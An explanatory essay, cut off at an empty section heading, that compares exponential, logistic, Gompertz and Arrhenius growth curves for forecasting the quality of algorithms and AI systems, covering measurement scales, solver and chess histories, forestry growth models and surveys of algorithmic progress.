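# Arrhenius, exponential and logistic curves for the quality of algorithms and AI systems over time

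## How the quality of an algorithm is measured

Growth curves are mathematical functions that describe how a quantity changes over time. Researchers who study algorithms (step-by-step procedures for solving a kind of problem) and artificial intelligence (AI) fit these curves to past measurements of quality, then extend them to forecast later ones. The exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year and has no ceiling. The logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off beneath a ceiling. The Arrhenius curve also has a ceiling, but it begins to slow early and approaches the ceiling very gradually. Its form comes from the chemist Svante Arrhenius's formula for how the speed of a reaction depends on temperature. A forecaster must choose which of these curves to extend.

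In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted eight curves to the early part of each of four records of AI capability. None of the eight has a built-in ceiling. The researchers scored the curves on how well they predicted later data, mainly over the following six months. On three of the four records, a pair of straight lines did best, one for "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) and one for the rest. Several accelerating curves scored close enough to the best that the researchers would not commit to a growth rate.

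The comparison used the logarithm of one of those records, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. A straight line through the logarithm of a number is an exponential curve through the number itself, so the "straight line" and the "exponential" can be the same forecast on different axes. A forecaster therefore has to decide what the vertical axis measures before choosing a curve.

### Five measures

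The simplest measure of quality is the time, or the number of elementary operations, that a program needs to solve a fixed problem. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reproduces timings for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, where the task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. One formula took a 1994 solver 310.93 seconds and a 1996 solver 0.02 seconds, a speed-up of roughly 15,000 times. On another, the 1994 solver reached the time limit of 1,800 seconds and the 1996 solver took 34.55 seconds, so the speed-up was at least 52-fold. Time limits like this can make slow programs look faster than they are. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes the same effect in a benchmark of optimisation software and treats its estimate of progress there as conservative.

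For systems that learn from data, researchers more often fix the result and measure how much compute, meaning how many arithmetic operations, it takes to train a system that reaches it. If an old design needs 10²⁰ operations to reach a given accuracy and a new design needs 10¹⁹, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. In a newsletter post on AI software, Epoch AI multiplies this gain by the compute a developer uses and calls the product "effective compute". A laboratory that uses 3×10¹⁹ operations to train the new design gets the same result as it would have with 3×10²⁰ operations on the old one.

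A test with right and wrong answers yields a percentage score. A system that answers 150 of 200 four-option questions correctly scores 75%, while random guessing scores about 25%. Mistakes in the answer key can hold a flawless system below 100%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI corrects for both effects in one of its indices by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing the result by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing rate. If the answer key has no mistakes, the 75% becomes (75 − 25)/(100 − 25), or about 67%.

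Chess engines have opponents in place of an answer key. The Elo rating, named after the chess master and physicist Arpad Elo, ranks players by their results against one another. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. After each event, players who beat their expected score gain points and players who fall short lose them. Only the difference between two ratings enters the formula.

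An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system with a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled human an hour. If its successor has a horizon of 240 minutes, the horizon has doubled twice. The best-known series of time horizon measurements comes from the research organisation METR.

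### Algorithms, hardware, data and spending

Any of these numbers can rise even if the algorithm did not improve, for example because the computer was faster, the training data was cleaner or the budget was larger.

The cleanest remedy is to vary one thing at a time. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran all six on a computer from 1999 and on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 200 problems and a limit of 15 minutes per problem. The new solvers on the old machine solved between 77 and 106 problems; the old solvers on the new machine solved between 71 and 93. Fichte and colleagues concluded that two decades of work on algorithms had mattered at least as much as two decades of work on hardware. Averages over each group of three solvers, calculated from their counts, show a complication:

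| Average number of problems solved | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The newer computer added 27 problems to the old solvers' average and 97 to the new solvers' average, so the contribution of hardware depends on which algorithm runs on it. The 97 may be too low, since the new solvers' average on the newer computer, 191, is close to the 200 problems available. Fichte and colleagues caution that other problem sets or solvers might give a different result.

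When quality is measured by speed, the gains from hardware and algorithms multiply. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) studied linear programming, which looks for the best value of a quantity under linear constraints. They estimate that hardware became about 20 times faster over the period and algorithms about nine times, for a total speedup of about 180. For the harder problems where some variables must be whole numbers, algorithms became around 50 times faster and the total speedup was about 1,000. Koch and colleagues warn that speedups vary greatly around these averages, and that the averages considerably understate the contribution of algorithms.

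Progress in commercial software is simpler to measure, because a researcher can rerun every old release on one machine. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that, by this method, solvers for whole-number problems doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. When old versions can't be rerun, researchers estimate how much hardware contributed and subtract that from overall progress. Grace uses this approach to estimate that algorithmic gains in her six fields were 50 to 100% as large as the hardware gains. A later review in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes the typical algorithmic gain across several areas of computing as equivalent to doubling the available compute every one to two years.

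The effects of data and spending are harder to separate from algorithmic quality. Epoch AI argues that much of what the literature calls algorithmic progress in AI may come from better training data. It also reports experiments in which the benefit of a new design grew with the amount of compute. The Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, at a scale of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3×10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at larger scales, a company that trains bigger models will record rising algorithmic efficiency even if it invents nothing. The experiments used far less compute than leading developers do, so any estimate of the effect at those developers' scale is an extrapolation.

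### Ratio, bounded and interval scales

Which curves make sense also depends on the type of scale on the vertical axis. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose. A ratio scale has a true zero, so one can only multiply every value by a constant, as in converting feet to inches. An interval scale has an arbitrary zero, so one can also add a constant. Celsius is an interval scale, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees.

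Speed, compute and task length lie on ratio scales, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task whatever the unit of time. Elo ratings and capability indices, which combine many test results into one number, lie on interval scales. Percentage scores need a separate category, the bounded scale, because they cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

Stevens allowed logarithms on ratio scales only, and this rules out the ordinary exponential curve for ratings. Exponential growth means a constant relative growth rate, (dQ/dt)/Q, and the level Q stands in the denominator. Moving the zero changes Q and leaves dQ/dt alone. Take an imaginary engine whose rating rises from 2,000 to 2,500 in ten years, and let the rating body add a constant to every player's rating. No predicted result changes, since every gap between players stays the same. An exponential curve through the two points gives this:

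| Constant added to every rating | Ratings at years 0 and 10 | Growth rate per year | Forecast for year 20, on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 and 2,500 | 2.2% | 3,125 |
| +1,000 | 3,000 and 3,500 | 1.5% | 3,083 |
| −1,900 | 100 and 600 | 17.9% | 5,500 |

A straight line through the same points forecasts 3,000 in every row.

Rating lists can shift as a whole. Grace found that all the top chess engines on one list lost about 200 points at the same time in 2012, which she attributes to a change of method. The zero of a capability index is also arbitrary. Ho and colleagues observe that adding the same constant to all their capability and difficulty estimates would fit the data equally well, so they set the zero at the difficulty of one particular test. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 35 or 46% higher than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the version of Sonnet.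 Epoch AI rescales such scores so that Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, a difference of 15%. The percentages depend on where each scale puts its zero, so they don't measure how much better GPT-5 is.

An exponential can validly be fitted to interval-scale data such as ratings if the baseline is estimated too. Epoch AI's comparison uses the form y = a + b·exp(ct), in which the constant a absorbs any shift of the zero. The parameter c is then the growth rate of the yearly gains, not of the level. Data can refute the claim that each year's gain in rating is 5% larger than the last, but they can't refute the claim that ratings grow by 5% a year until somebody fixes the zero. Logistic and Arrhenius curves need the same extra constant on an interval scale, which adds a parameter to estimate from what is often a short series.

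### One history, three descriptions

The scales connect through a piece of algebra. Let p be a system's success rate. Its odds are p/(1 − p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose the log-odds rise in a straight line with slope r and pass through zero at time t_m:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = r(t − t_m).

Taking the exponential of both sides gives the odds, which grow exponentially:

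p/(1 − p) = exp(r(t − t_m)).

Solving for p gives a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − t_m))).

Elo's formula has the same structure with 10 as its base. Dividing A's expected score by B's gives 10^((R_A − R_B)/400), so every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten. (Where draws occur, "odds" means this ratio of expected scores.) Now let an engine gain 50 points a year, roughly the long-run pace that Grace reports for chess programs, and let it play every year against an opponent that never changes:

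| Year | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1.0% |
| 8 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |
| 16 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
| 24 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 32 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |

Progress is linear when plotted as the lead and exponential when plotted as the odds, with a doubling time of about 2.4 years. Plotted as the expected score, it follows a logistic curve that passed its inflection point in year 16 and had almost stopped rising by year 32. All three descriptions are correct, but the engine's improvement never slowed. The expected score in the last column has a ceiling because no player can score more than 100%, so the ceiling is not evidence of a limit on how well a machine can play.

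Researchers who compare AI systems across tests use the same logistic function. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test records for AI agents, uses the Rasch model, in which the probability that a system completes a task is 1/(1 + exp(difficulty − ability)). A system whose ability is 2.3 units above the task's difficulty has a 91% success rate, the same as a chess player with a 400-point lead. Ho and colleagues add a slope for each test and fit the model to 179 AI models and 38 tests. Their calculation doesn't use dates, yet the estimated capability of the leading models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. Capability also closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon, and by their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. AI progress over these years therefore looks linear in capability and exponential in task length, and it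 should look roughly logistic on any single test.

The algebra cannot show that log-odds rise in a straight line. That has to be tested with data, and bounded scores are poor evidence near their limits. On a test of 200 questions, going from 100 right answers to 101 raises the log-odds by the equivalent of 3.5 Elo points, while going from 198 to 199 raises them by the equivalent of 121 Elo points. One lucky answer near the top can look like more than two years of progress at the pace in the table. Errors in the answer key can instead hide progress. If 5% of the key is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95%, so its log-odds level off at odds of 19 to 1 even if the system keeps improving.

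## The three curves and what each assumes

A growth curve can be written as a formula, which gives the level Q at each time t, or as a growth law, which gives the growth rate dQ/dt at each level. Each follows from the other by calculus, but the growth law shows more clearly what a forecaster must assume about where improvement comes from.

### Exponential growth

The exponential curve has the simplest law:

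dQ/dt = rQ, which gives Q = Q₀·exp(rt),

where Q₀ is the level at time zero. The relative growth rate is always r, so the doubling time is always ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r. With r = 0.35 per year, quality doubles roughly every two years.

On an exponential curve, a system that is twice as good gains twice as much in the next year. This could happen because better tools help people build better tools, or because research gets harder while the resources behind it grow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard model from the economics of ideas, in which the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the compute devoted to research, E, and on a factor A^(1−β). A is the current level of algorithms, and a higher β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as A grows.

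Suppose the speed is the product of these factors, dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E. If β = 0 and E is constant, A grows exponentially. If β = 1 and E is constant, A rises by the same amount every year. But if β = 1 and E grows exponentially, A also grows exponentially. Exponential progress therefore doesn't show that ideas are as easy to find as they used to be. The budget may have kept rising, in which case a forecaster who extends the curve is assuming that the budget will keep rising.

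### Logistic growth

The logistic law adds a brake:

dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/Q∞).

At 1% of the ceiling, the relative growth rate is 99% of r. At half the ceiling it is half of r, and at 90% it is a tenth. To solve the equation, take the ratio of what the field has achieved to what remains, Q/(Q∞ − Q). The relative growth rate of this ratio is (dQ/dt)·[1/Q + 1/(Q∞ − Q)], which simplifies to r. The ratio therefore grows exponentially, like the odds in the chess example, and the same rearrangement gives

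Q = Q∞/(1 + exp(−r(t − t_m))),

where t_m is the moment at which Q passes half the ceiling.

Forecasters took the logistic curve from the study of epidemics, according to *Growth Models*, a textbook chapter on forecasting. Every infected person can infect others, but the number of people left to infect keeps shrinking. The equivalent assumption for algorithms would be a fixed stock of possible improvements. Known improvements would help researchers find more, but the chance that a find is new would fall in proportion to the number left to discover.

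It is less clear why the brake should have exactly this strength. Multiplying out the law gives rQ − rQ²/Q∞, so the brake is proportional to the square of Q. Zeide (1993), in *Analysis of Growth Equations*, a review of the curves that biologists fit to trees, complains that the only reason given for the exponent is that 2 is the next whole number after 1. This exponent makes the curve symmetric, so anyone who forecasts with a logistic curve assumes that the climb from 50% to 99% of the ceiling will take as long as the climb from 1% to 50%.

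Several logistic curves together can look exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) contains a proof about the product of k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time. While all k curves are well before their inflection points, the product grows exponentially. Each curve that levels off stops contributing, so the relative growth rate falls step by step, and the product levels off after the last inflection point. AI progress could therefore look exponential even if every technique has a ceiling. If AI progress works this way, the paper argues, exponential growth continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive.

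### Arrhenius growth

The Arrhenius curve is easiest to start from its formula:

Q = Q∞·exp(−τ/t).

Here t is the time since the field began, and τ (tau) is a constant, in years, that sets how slowly the curve unfolds. Differentiating gives the speed of growth:

dQ/dt = Q·τ/t².

To express this through the level instead of the date, take logarithms of the formula. That gives ln(Q∞/Q) = τ/t, so 1/t = ln(Q∞/Q)/τ. Substituting for 1/t² yields the growth law:

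dQ/dt = Q·[ln(Q∞/Q)]²/τ.

The logarithm of Q∞/Q is proportional to the number of doublings left before the ceiling. A program at 1% of its maximum speed has about 6.6 doublings left, and at 10% it has about 3.3. On the Arrhenius curve, halving the number of doublings left cuts the relative growth rate to a quarter, so the rate drops by three quarters between 1% and 10% of the ceiling. On a logistic curve it drops by only 9% over the same range. A forecaster who uses the Arrhenius curve therefore assumes that improvement builds on past improvement, as in the exponential, but that the slowdown begins while most of the possible progress remains.

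The two versions of the law, one with t and one with Q, agree as long as work on a problem continues without a break. If everybody stops for ten years, progress resumes at a slower pace in the version with t, because the field has aged, but at the old pace in the version with Q, because only the level counts. Age is a plausible cause of slow growth in trees, but for algorithms the version with Q seems easier to believe, because a neglected problem doesn't become harder.

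The Gompertz curve, which the actuary Benjamin Gompertz introduced in 1825 to describe the ages of human populations, has the same law without the square:

dQ/dt = rQ·ln(Q∞/Q).

On a Gompertz curve, halving the number of doublings left halves the relative growth rate. This places the curve between the logistic and the Arrhenius, as the inflection points show. If u = ln(Q∞/Q), then Q = Q∞·exp(−u), and the speed of growth is proportional to u·exp(−u) on a Gompertz curve and to u²·exp(−u) on an Arrhenius curve. The Gompertz curve therefore has its inflection at u = 1, where Q is 36.8% of the ceiling, and the Arrhenius curve at u = 2, where Q is 13.5% of the ceiling. The logistic curve has its inflection at 50%.

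### From temperature to time

In chemistry, the Arrhenius equation is

k = A·exp(−E_a/(RT)).

The rate constant k measures the speed of the reaction, T is the absolute temperature and R is a physical constant. E_a is the activation energy, the minimum energy that molecules need to react. A is the value that k would approach if the temperature rose without limit. Arrhenius proposed the equation in 1889, building on work by the Dutch chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff.

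Molecules at any temperature have a range of energies, and only those above the activation energy E_a can react. Heating a substance increases the share of molecules that can react, and a modest rise in temperature can increase it a lot. With an E_a of 60 kilojoules per mole, going from 25 °C to 35 °C makes the reaction about 2.2 times as fast.

The Arrhenius equation becomes a growth curve when time t replaces temperature T, quality Q replaces k, the ceiling Q∞ replaces A, and τ replaces E_a/R. This gives Q = Q∞·exp(−τ/t). As the field ages, it "warms up" and a growing share of some potential becomes available.

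This is only an analogy. Chemists can explain why heat moves molecules over a barrier, but the passage of time doesn't give a research field anything like heat. The curve's success in chemistry is also little evidence that its middle and top, which matter most to forecasters, are right, because chemists work at the very bottom of the S-shape. In the example above, E_a/(RT) is about 24 at room temperature, so k is a few hundred-billionths of A, and the inflection point would come at about 3,300 °C.

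The equation also allows a quite different growth curve. Keep the temperature fixed and let every gain raise the barrier to the next one, so that the activation energy increases in proportion to Q. After merging the constants, the growth law is

dQ/dt = A·exp(−Q/q),

where A is now the speed of growth at Q = 0, and q is the gain that cuts the speed to 1/e of its value, or about 37%. Separating the variables gives exp(Q/q)·dQ = A·dt. With Q = 0 at time zero, integrating gives

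Q = q·ln(1 + At/q).

This is logarithmic growth. It has no ceiling, but it slows from the first day, so it has no inflection point and equal gains take longer and longer. In the long run, each doubling of the elapsed time adds about 0.69q.

The assumption is plausible for algorithms, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. But the outcome depends on the scale used to measure quality. If Q is the logarithm of a program's speed, the speed itself grows as a power of time, (1 + At/q)^q, so it is far from stagnating.

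Chemists call this law the Elovich equation and use it to model how fast a substance sticks to a solid surface. *Advanced Chemical Kinetics* gives it as dq/dt = α·exp(−βq), where q is the amount already on the surface. *Kinetics of activated chemisorption. Part 1* reports that measurements deviate from it early in the process, and *Kinetics of Adsorption* says it holds only in the middle of the process.

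The name "Arrhenius" does not determine whether progress has a limit. Quality approaches a ceiling if the barrier is fixed and time replaces temperature, but it grows without limit if the barrier rises while the temperature stays fixed. Below, "Arrhenius curve" always means Q∞·exp(−τ/t).

### The log-reciprocal curve in forestry

Foresters arrived at the same formula by modeling tree growth. They call it the log-reciprocal curve because taking logarithms gives ln Q = ln Q∞ − τ/t, a straight line in the reciprocal of time. They also call it the Schumacher curve, after F. X. Schumacher, who published it in 1939. *Allometric equations and growth functions*, a set of forestry notes from Lisbon, explains that he started from the hypothesis that a tree's relative growth rate is proportional to 1/t². Zeide credits two earlier researchers, Terazaki in 1915 and Johnson in 1935, with proposing the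 formula independently. *Parametric Growth Curve Modeling* lists the "logarithmic reciprocal" among the popular growth models, along with the logistic and Gompertz curves.

A more flexible version, the Korf curve, raises time to a power m:

Q = Q∞·exp(−κ/t^m).

With m = 1, the Korf curve is the Arrhenius curve. A smaller m gives an even longer tail. Long-tailed curves describe some kinds of growth well. Zeide reports that, on average diameters from thousands of trees, the typical error of the Korf curve was 3.4 times smaller than that of the Gompertz curve and 4.8 times smaller than that of the logistic. All three have the same number of parameters, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the difference.

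The long tail may come from averaging over many individuals. Zeide sorted growth equations into two families. In one, which includes the Korf curve, the term that slows growth is a power of age, which gives a longer tail. In the other, which includes the Gompertz and logistic curves, it is an exponential function of age. He then fitted a general equation from each family to measurements of 100 Norway spruces. The two equations were equally accurate on single trees, but the power-of-age equation was more accurate on averages over groups of trees, for height, diameter and volume. The data came from a single set of Alpine spruces, and Zeide calls the result preliminary.

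### The search for an Arrhenius curve in AI

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted an Arrhenius curve to the quality of algorithms or AI systems over calendar time. The main forecasting papers use other curves. METR considers linear, hyperbolic, exponential, double exponential and logistic curves for its time horizons in an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Neither that list nor the eight curves that Epoch AI compared includes the Arrhenius curve.

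The nearest relative describes repeated attempts instead of years. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let language models try each problem up to 10,000 times and counted the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. They found that this share, c, often followed

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where k is the number of attempts per problem and a and b are fitted constants. When a and b are negative, this is the Korf curve with attempts in the place of age and a ceiling of 100%. With b = −1 it is exactly the Arrhenius form.

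The measured values of b seem to be well above −1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solved 82.9% of a sample of mathematics problems within 100 attempts and 98.44% within 10,000. A curve through these two points has b ≈ −0.54. On a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, which gives b ≈ −0.21. These are rough calculations from two points each, but they imply longer tails than the Arrhenius curve's. Brown and colleagues note that some of their results don't follow the formula closely.

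*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why such curves arise. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. This probability shrinks exponentially as k grows, so no single problem has a long tail. But a test contains many problems, and after many attempts nearly all the remaining failures come from the few with a tiny p. The tail is longer when there are more of these problems. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent −b exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). (Their b is positive and corresponds to −b in the formula above.) *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same kind of power law from a general distribution of difficulties.

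An even spread of difficulty down to p = 0 gives an exponent of −1, the Arrhenius case. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 10%. The average share solved can then be compared with exp(−10/k), the Arrhenius curve that it approaches for large k:

| Attempts per problem | Average share solved | exp(−10/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 37.6% | 36.8% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 90.5% |

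The two agree closely from ten attempts onward but not at all at the start. A spread of difficulties can therefore explain the slow approach to the ceiling but not the S-shape, because the average share solved rises fastest at the first attempt.

The argument would also carry over from attempts to calendar time only if researchers made independent attempts at a steady rate and never learned from their failures, which isn't how real research works. The result gives a forecaster some reason to expect long tails on tests that mix easy problems with nearly impossible ones, but less help in predicting how long a particular tail will be. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that, with a fixed number of attempts per problem, even an unlimited supply of problems only partly determines the success rate at larger numbers of attempts. Different mixtures of very hard problems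 can produce identical results up to that fixed number and different results beyond it.

### Properties compared

The table below follows from the formulas. Times for the Arrhenius curve are measured from the start date t₀, so t becomes t − t₀ when t₀ is not zero.

| | Exponential | Logistic | Gompertz | Arrhenius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth law, dQ/dt | rQ | rQ(1 − Q/Q∞) | rQ·ln(Q∞/Q) | Q·[ln(Q∞/Q)]²/τ |
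| Ceiling | None | Q∞ | Q∞ | Q∞ |
| Inflection point | None | t_m, at 50% of ceiling | t_m, at 36.8% | τ/2, at 13.5% |
| Reaches 50% | – | t_m | t_m + 0.37/r | 1.44τ |
| Reaches 90% | – | t_m + 2.2/r | t_m + 2.3/r | 9.5τ |
| Reaches 99% | – | t_m + 4.6/r | t_m + 4.6/r | 99.5τ |
| Straight-line test | ln Q against t | ln(Q/(Q∞ − Q)) against t | ln[ln(Q∞/Q)] against t | ln Q against 1/(t − t₀) |

If a field takes ten years to climb from 10% to 50% of its ceiling, then on a logistic curve it takes another ten years to reach 90% and 11 more to reach 99%. On a Gompertz curve, those two steps take 16 and 20 years. On an Arrhenius curve, they take 80 and almost 900 years.

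Near the ceiling, the remaining gap on an Arrhenius curve is roughly τ/t of the ceiling, so halving it takes as long as the whole history of the field up to that point. On a logistic curve, halving a small gap always takes the same time, about 0.69/r. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the practical effect of this difference on repeated attempts: a failure rate that falls exponentially reaches any target after a handful of attempts, whereas each halving of a power-law failure rate multiplies the number of attempts needed. The type of curve therefore matters greatly to a user who needs 99% reliability, even if both curves have a ceiling of 100%.

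The choice of curve also affects the ceiling that a forecaster infers from early data. Lee (2000), in *The Predictive Ability of Seven Sigmoid Curves used in Modelling Forestry Growth*, drew seven S-shaped curves through the same inflection point, at a height of 5 and with the same slope. The ceiling was 13.6 for the Gompertz curve and 36.9 for the log-reciprocal curve. (It is 10 for a logistic curve through that point.) When Lee fitted the curves to 22 stands of pine, the log-reciprocal curve again predicted the highest ceilings, but it did not fit the data better than the others.

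### Straight-line tests

Each curve becomes a straight line on suitable axes, so its fit can be checked quickly by eye. The exponential is the easiest to check because the test needs only the data. *Growth Models* applies this test to IBM's worldwide sales. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of sales from 1947 to 1964 came within 3% of the actual figure in each of the next three years, although it missed the 1963 figure, which was included in the fit, by 22%.

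Plotting data for the logistic test requires a value for the ceiling. If that value is too high, the plotted line bends downwards near the end, and if it is too low, the line bends upwards. The ceiling may be known for a percentage score, apart from errors in the answer key, but it usually isn't known for speed or task length.

Chemists use the Arrhenius test to measure activation energies, with temperature in place of time. The line has slope −τ and vertical intercept ln Q∞, so the test estimates the ceiling, but it requires the start date t₀ as an input. This isn't a problem for chemists, because absolute zero is the same for every reaction, and it is rarely a problem for foresters, who usually know how old a tree is. *Allometric equations and growth functions* describes a version of the log-reciprocal curve with an adjustable start, and describes the extra parameter as having limited value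 except for planted trees that began as seedlings of some size. For computer chess, the start could be the first paper, the first working program or the first tournament, so t₀ would have to be estimated from the data.

If the ceiling Q∞ is known, a different plot avoids having to guess the start date t₀. Since ln(Q∞/Q) = τ/(t − t₀), the reciprocal 1/ln(Q∞/Q) rises in a straight line with slope 1/τ and crosses zero at t₀. This plot suits test scores, which have a known maximum. If both the ceiling and the start date are unknown, the forecaster must estimate three constants, compared with two for the exponential, and a curve with more constants tends to look straighter whether or not it is right.

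*Kinetics of chemisorption. Deducing kinetic laws from experimental data* criticises earlier work, including work with the Elovich equation, for applying rate laws outside the range where they hold. The plotting methods had let researchers shift the region where the law matched the data and play down the data outside it. A forecaster who can adjust the start date t₀ has the same freedom, so a straight line on Arrhenius axes is weak evidence unless t₀ is set independently of the fit.

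### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quality measure is 8.2 in year 4 and 18.9 in year 6, and that its ceiling, if it has one, is 100. An Arrhenius curve through these points has τ = 10 and a start date of year 0, because ln(100/8.2) is 2.5, ln(100/18.9) is 1.67, and multiplying each by its year gives 10. A logistic curve through the same points has r = 0.48 and reaches half the ceiling just after year 9. An exponential has r = 0.42, or a doubling time of about 1.7 years.

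| Year | Arrhenius | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 37 | 61 | 100 |
| 20 | 61 | 99.5 | about 6,450 |

In year 5 the three curves are within about one point of each other, which is less than the measurement error of many tests. By year 10 the exponential curve has reached 100, while the Arrhenius curve is at 37. By year 20 the logistic curve has nearly reached its ceiling, and the Arrhenius curve is about three fifths of the way there. A Gompertz curve through the same two points gives 48 in year 10 and 91 in year 20.

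Older data would help distinguish the Arrhenius curve from the other two, since in year 2 it is at a fifth of their level. Such data would hardly help distinguish the logistic from the exponential, which differ by only 0.3 in that year. METR makes this point about time horizons in its appendix. The early part of a logistic curve looks so much like an exponential that, without signs of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

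The unknown start date makes matters worse for the Arrhenius curve. If the ceiling isn't known to be 100, many start dates are compatible with the same two measurements:

| Start date | Implied ceiling | Level in year 5 | Forecast for year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year −2 | 230 | 13.2 | 93 |
| Year 0 | 100 | 13.5 | 61 |
| Year 2 | 43 | 14.3 | 36 |

Moving the assumed start of the field by four years changes the ceiling by a factor of five but the level in year 5 by about one point.

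Measurements that span more of the range make the curves much easier to tell apart. *Growth Models* uses the share of American households with a television set, and draws several curves from 9% in 1950 to 85% in 1959, with a ceiling of 99%. For 1954, halfway along, the exponential gives 24% and the logistic 38%, so one survey that year could have separated them. For 1970 the exponential gives an impossible 1,322%. The actual figures closely followed a different curve, which has no S-shape and closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling each year.

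## Algorithms for mathematical problems

Mathematical problems allow a cleaner test of the three curves than most data on AI, because the task, such as sorting a list, never changes. For some problems, mathematicians have also proved how fast any algorithm can be, so the upper limit on quality is known without curve fitting.

Five problems have long records: sorting (putting a list in order), maximum flow (finding the most traffic a network can carry from one point to another), factoring (splitting a whole number into primes), linear programming, and Boolean satisfiability (SAT). Chess is a similar fixed task, although its ratings depend on the opponents.

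### Worst-case time complexity

Computer scientists usually compare algorithms by worst-case time complexity, which describes how the number of steps for the hardest input of size n grows with n. They keep only the fastest-growing term and drop its constant multiplier, so an algorithm that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps has complexity O(n²).

An improvement in complexity is worth more on larger problems. Simple sorting methods take about n² steps and better ones about n·log n (with logarithms to base 2):

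| n | n² | n·log n | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | about 20 million | about 50,000 |

The same discovery is therefore a 100-fold or a 50,000-fold gain, depending on the problem size that a forecaster plots.

The largest gains come from replacing an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one, whose number of steps grows as a fixed power of the problem size n. With an n² algorithm, for example, doubling n quadruples the work. *How quickly do algorithms improve?* (Gordon, 2021) compares exponential problems to a combination lock. One ten-digit dial is easy to crack by trying every setting, but each extra dial multiplies the work by ten, and trying every combination of 50 dials is practically impossible.

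### A survey of 113 algorithm families

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) collected important problems from 57 textbooks and traced their histories through more than 1,137 research papers. They call all the algorithms for one problem a family. Their survey covers 113 families, with an average of eight algorithms each. They included only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, and counted an improvement only when it lowered the family's worst-case complexity. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

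For a given problem size n, the survey divided the number of steps the old algorithm needs by the number the new one needs. A ratio of R over t years gives an average improvement of R^(1/t) − 1 per year. The survey compared this rate with a benchmark of chip performance. According to *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier version of the survey, that benchmark rose about 50,000-fold after 1978, or roughly 32% a year up to 2017.

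| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. Sherry and Thompson counted a change from one exponential algorithm to another as zero improvement, because large problems remain impractical to solve either way. Some families without measured progress may therefore have become much faster on small inputs.

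Dropping the constant multipliers could favour algorithms that are fast in theory but not in practice. To check this, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed fuller step counts for 65% of the families and found nearly identical improvements. Matrix multiplication is a known exception because its theoretically fastest algorithms have constants too large for practical use.

### Jumps and flat periods

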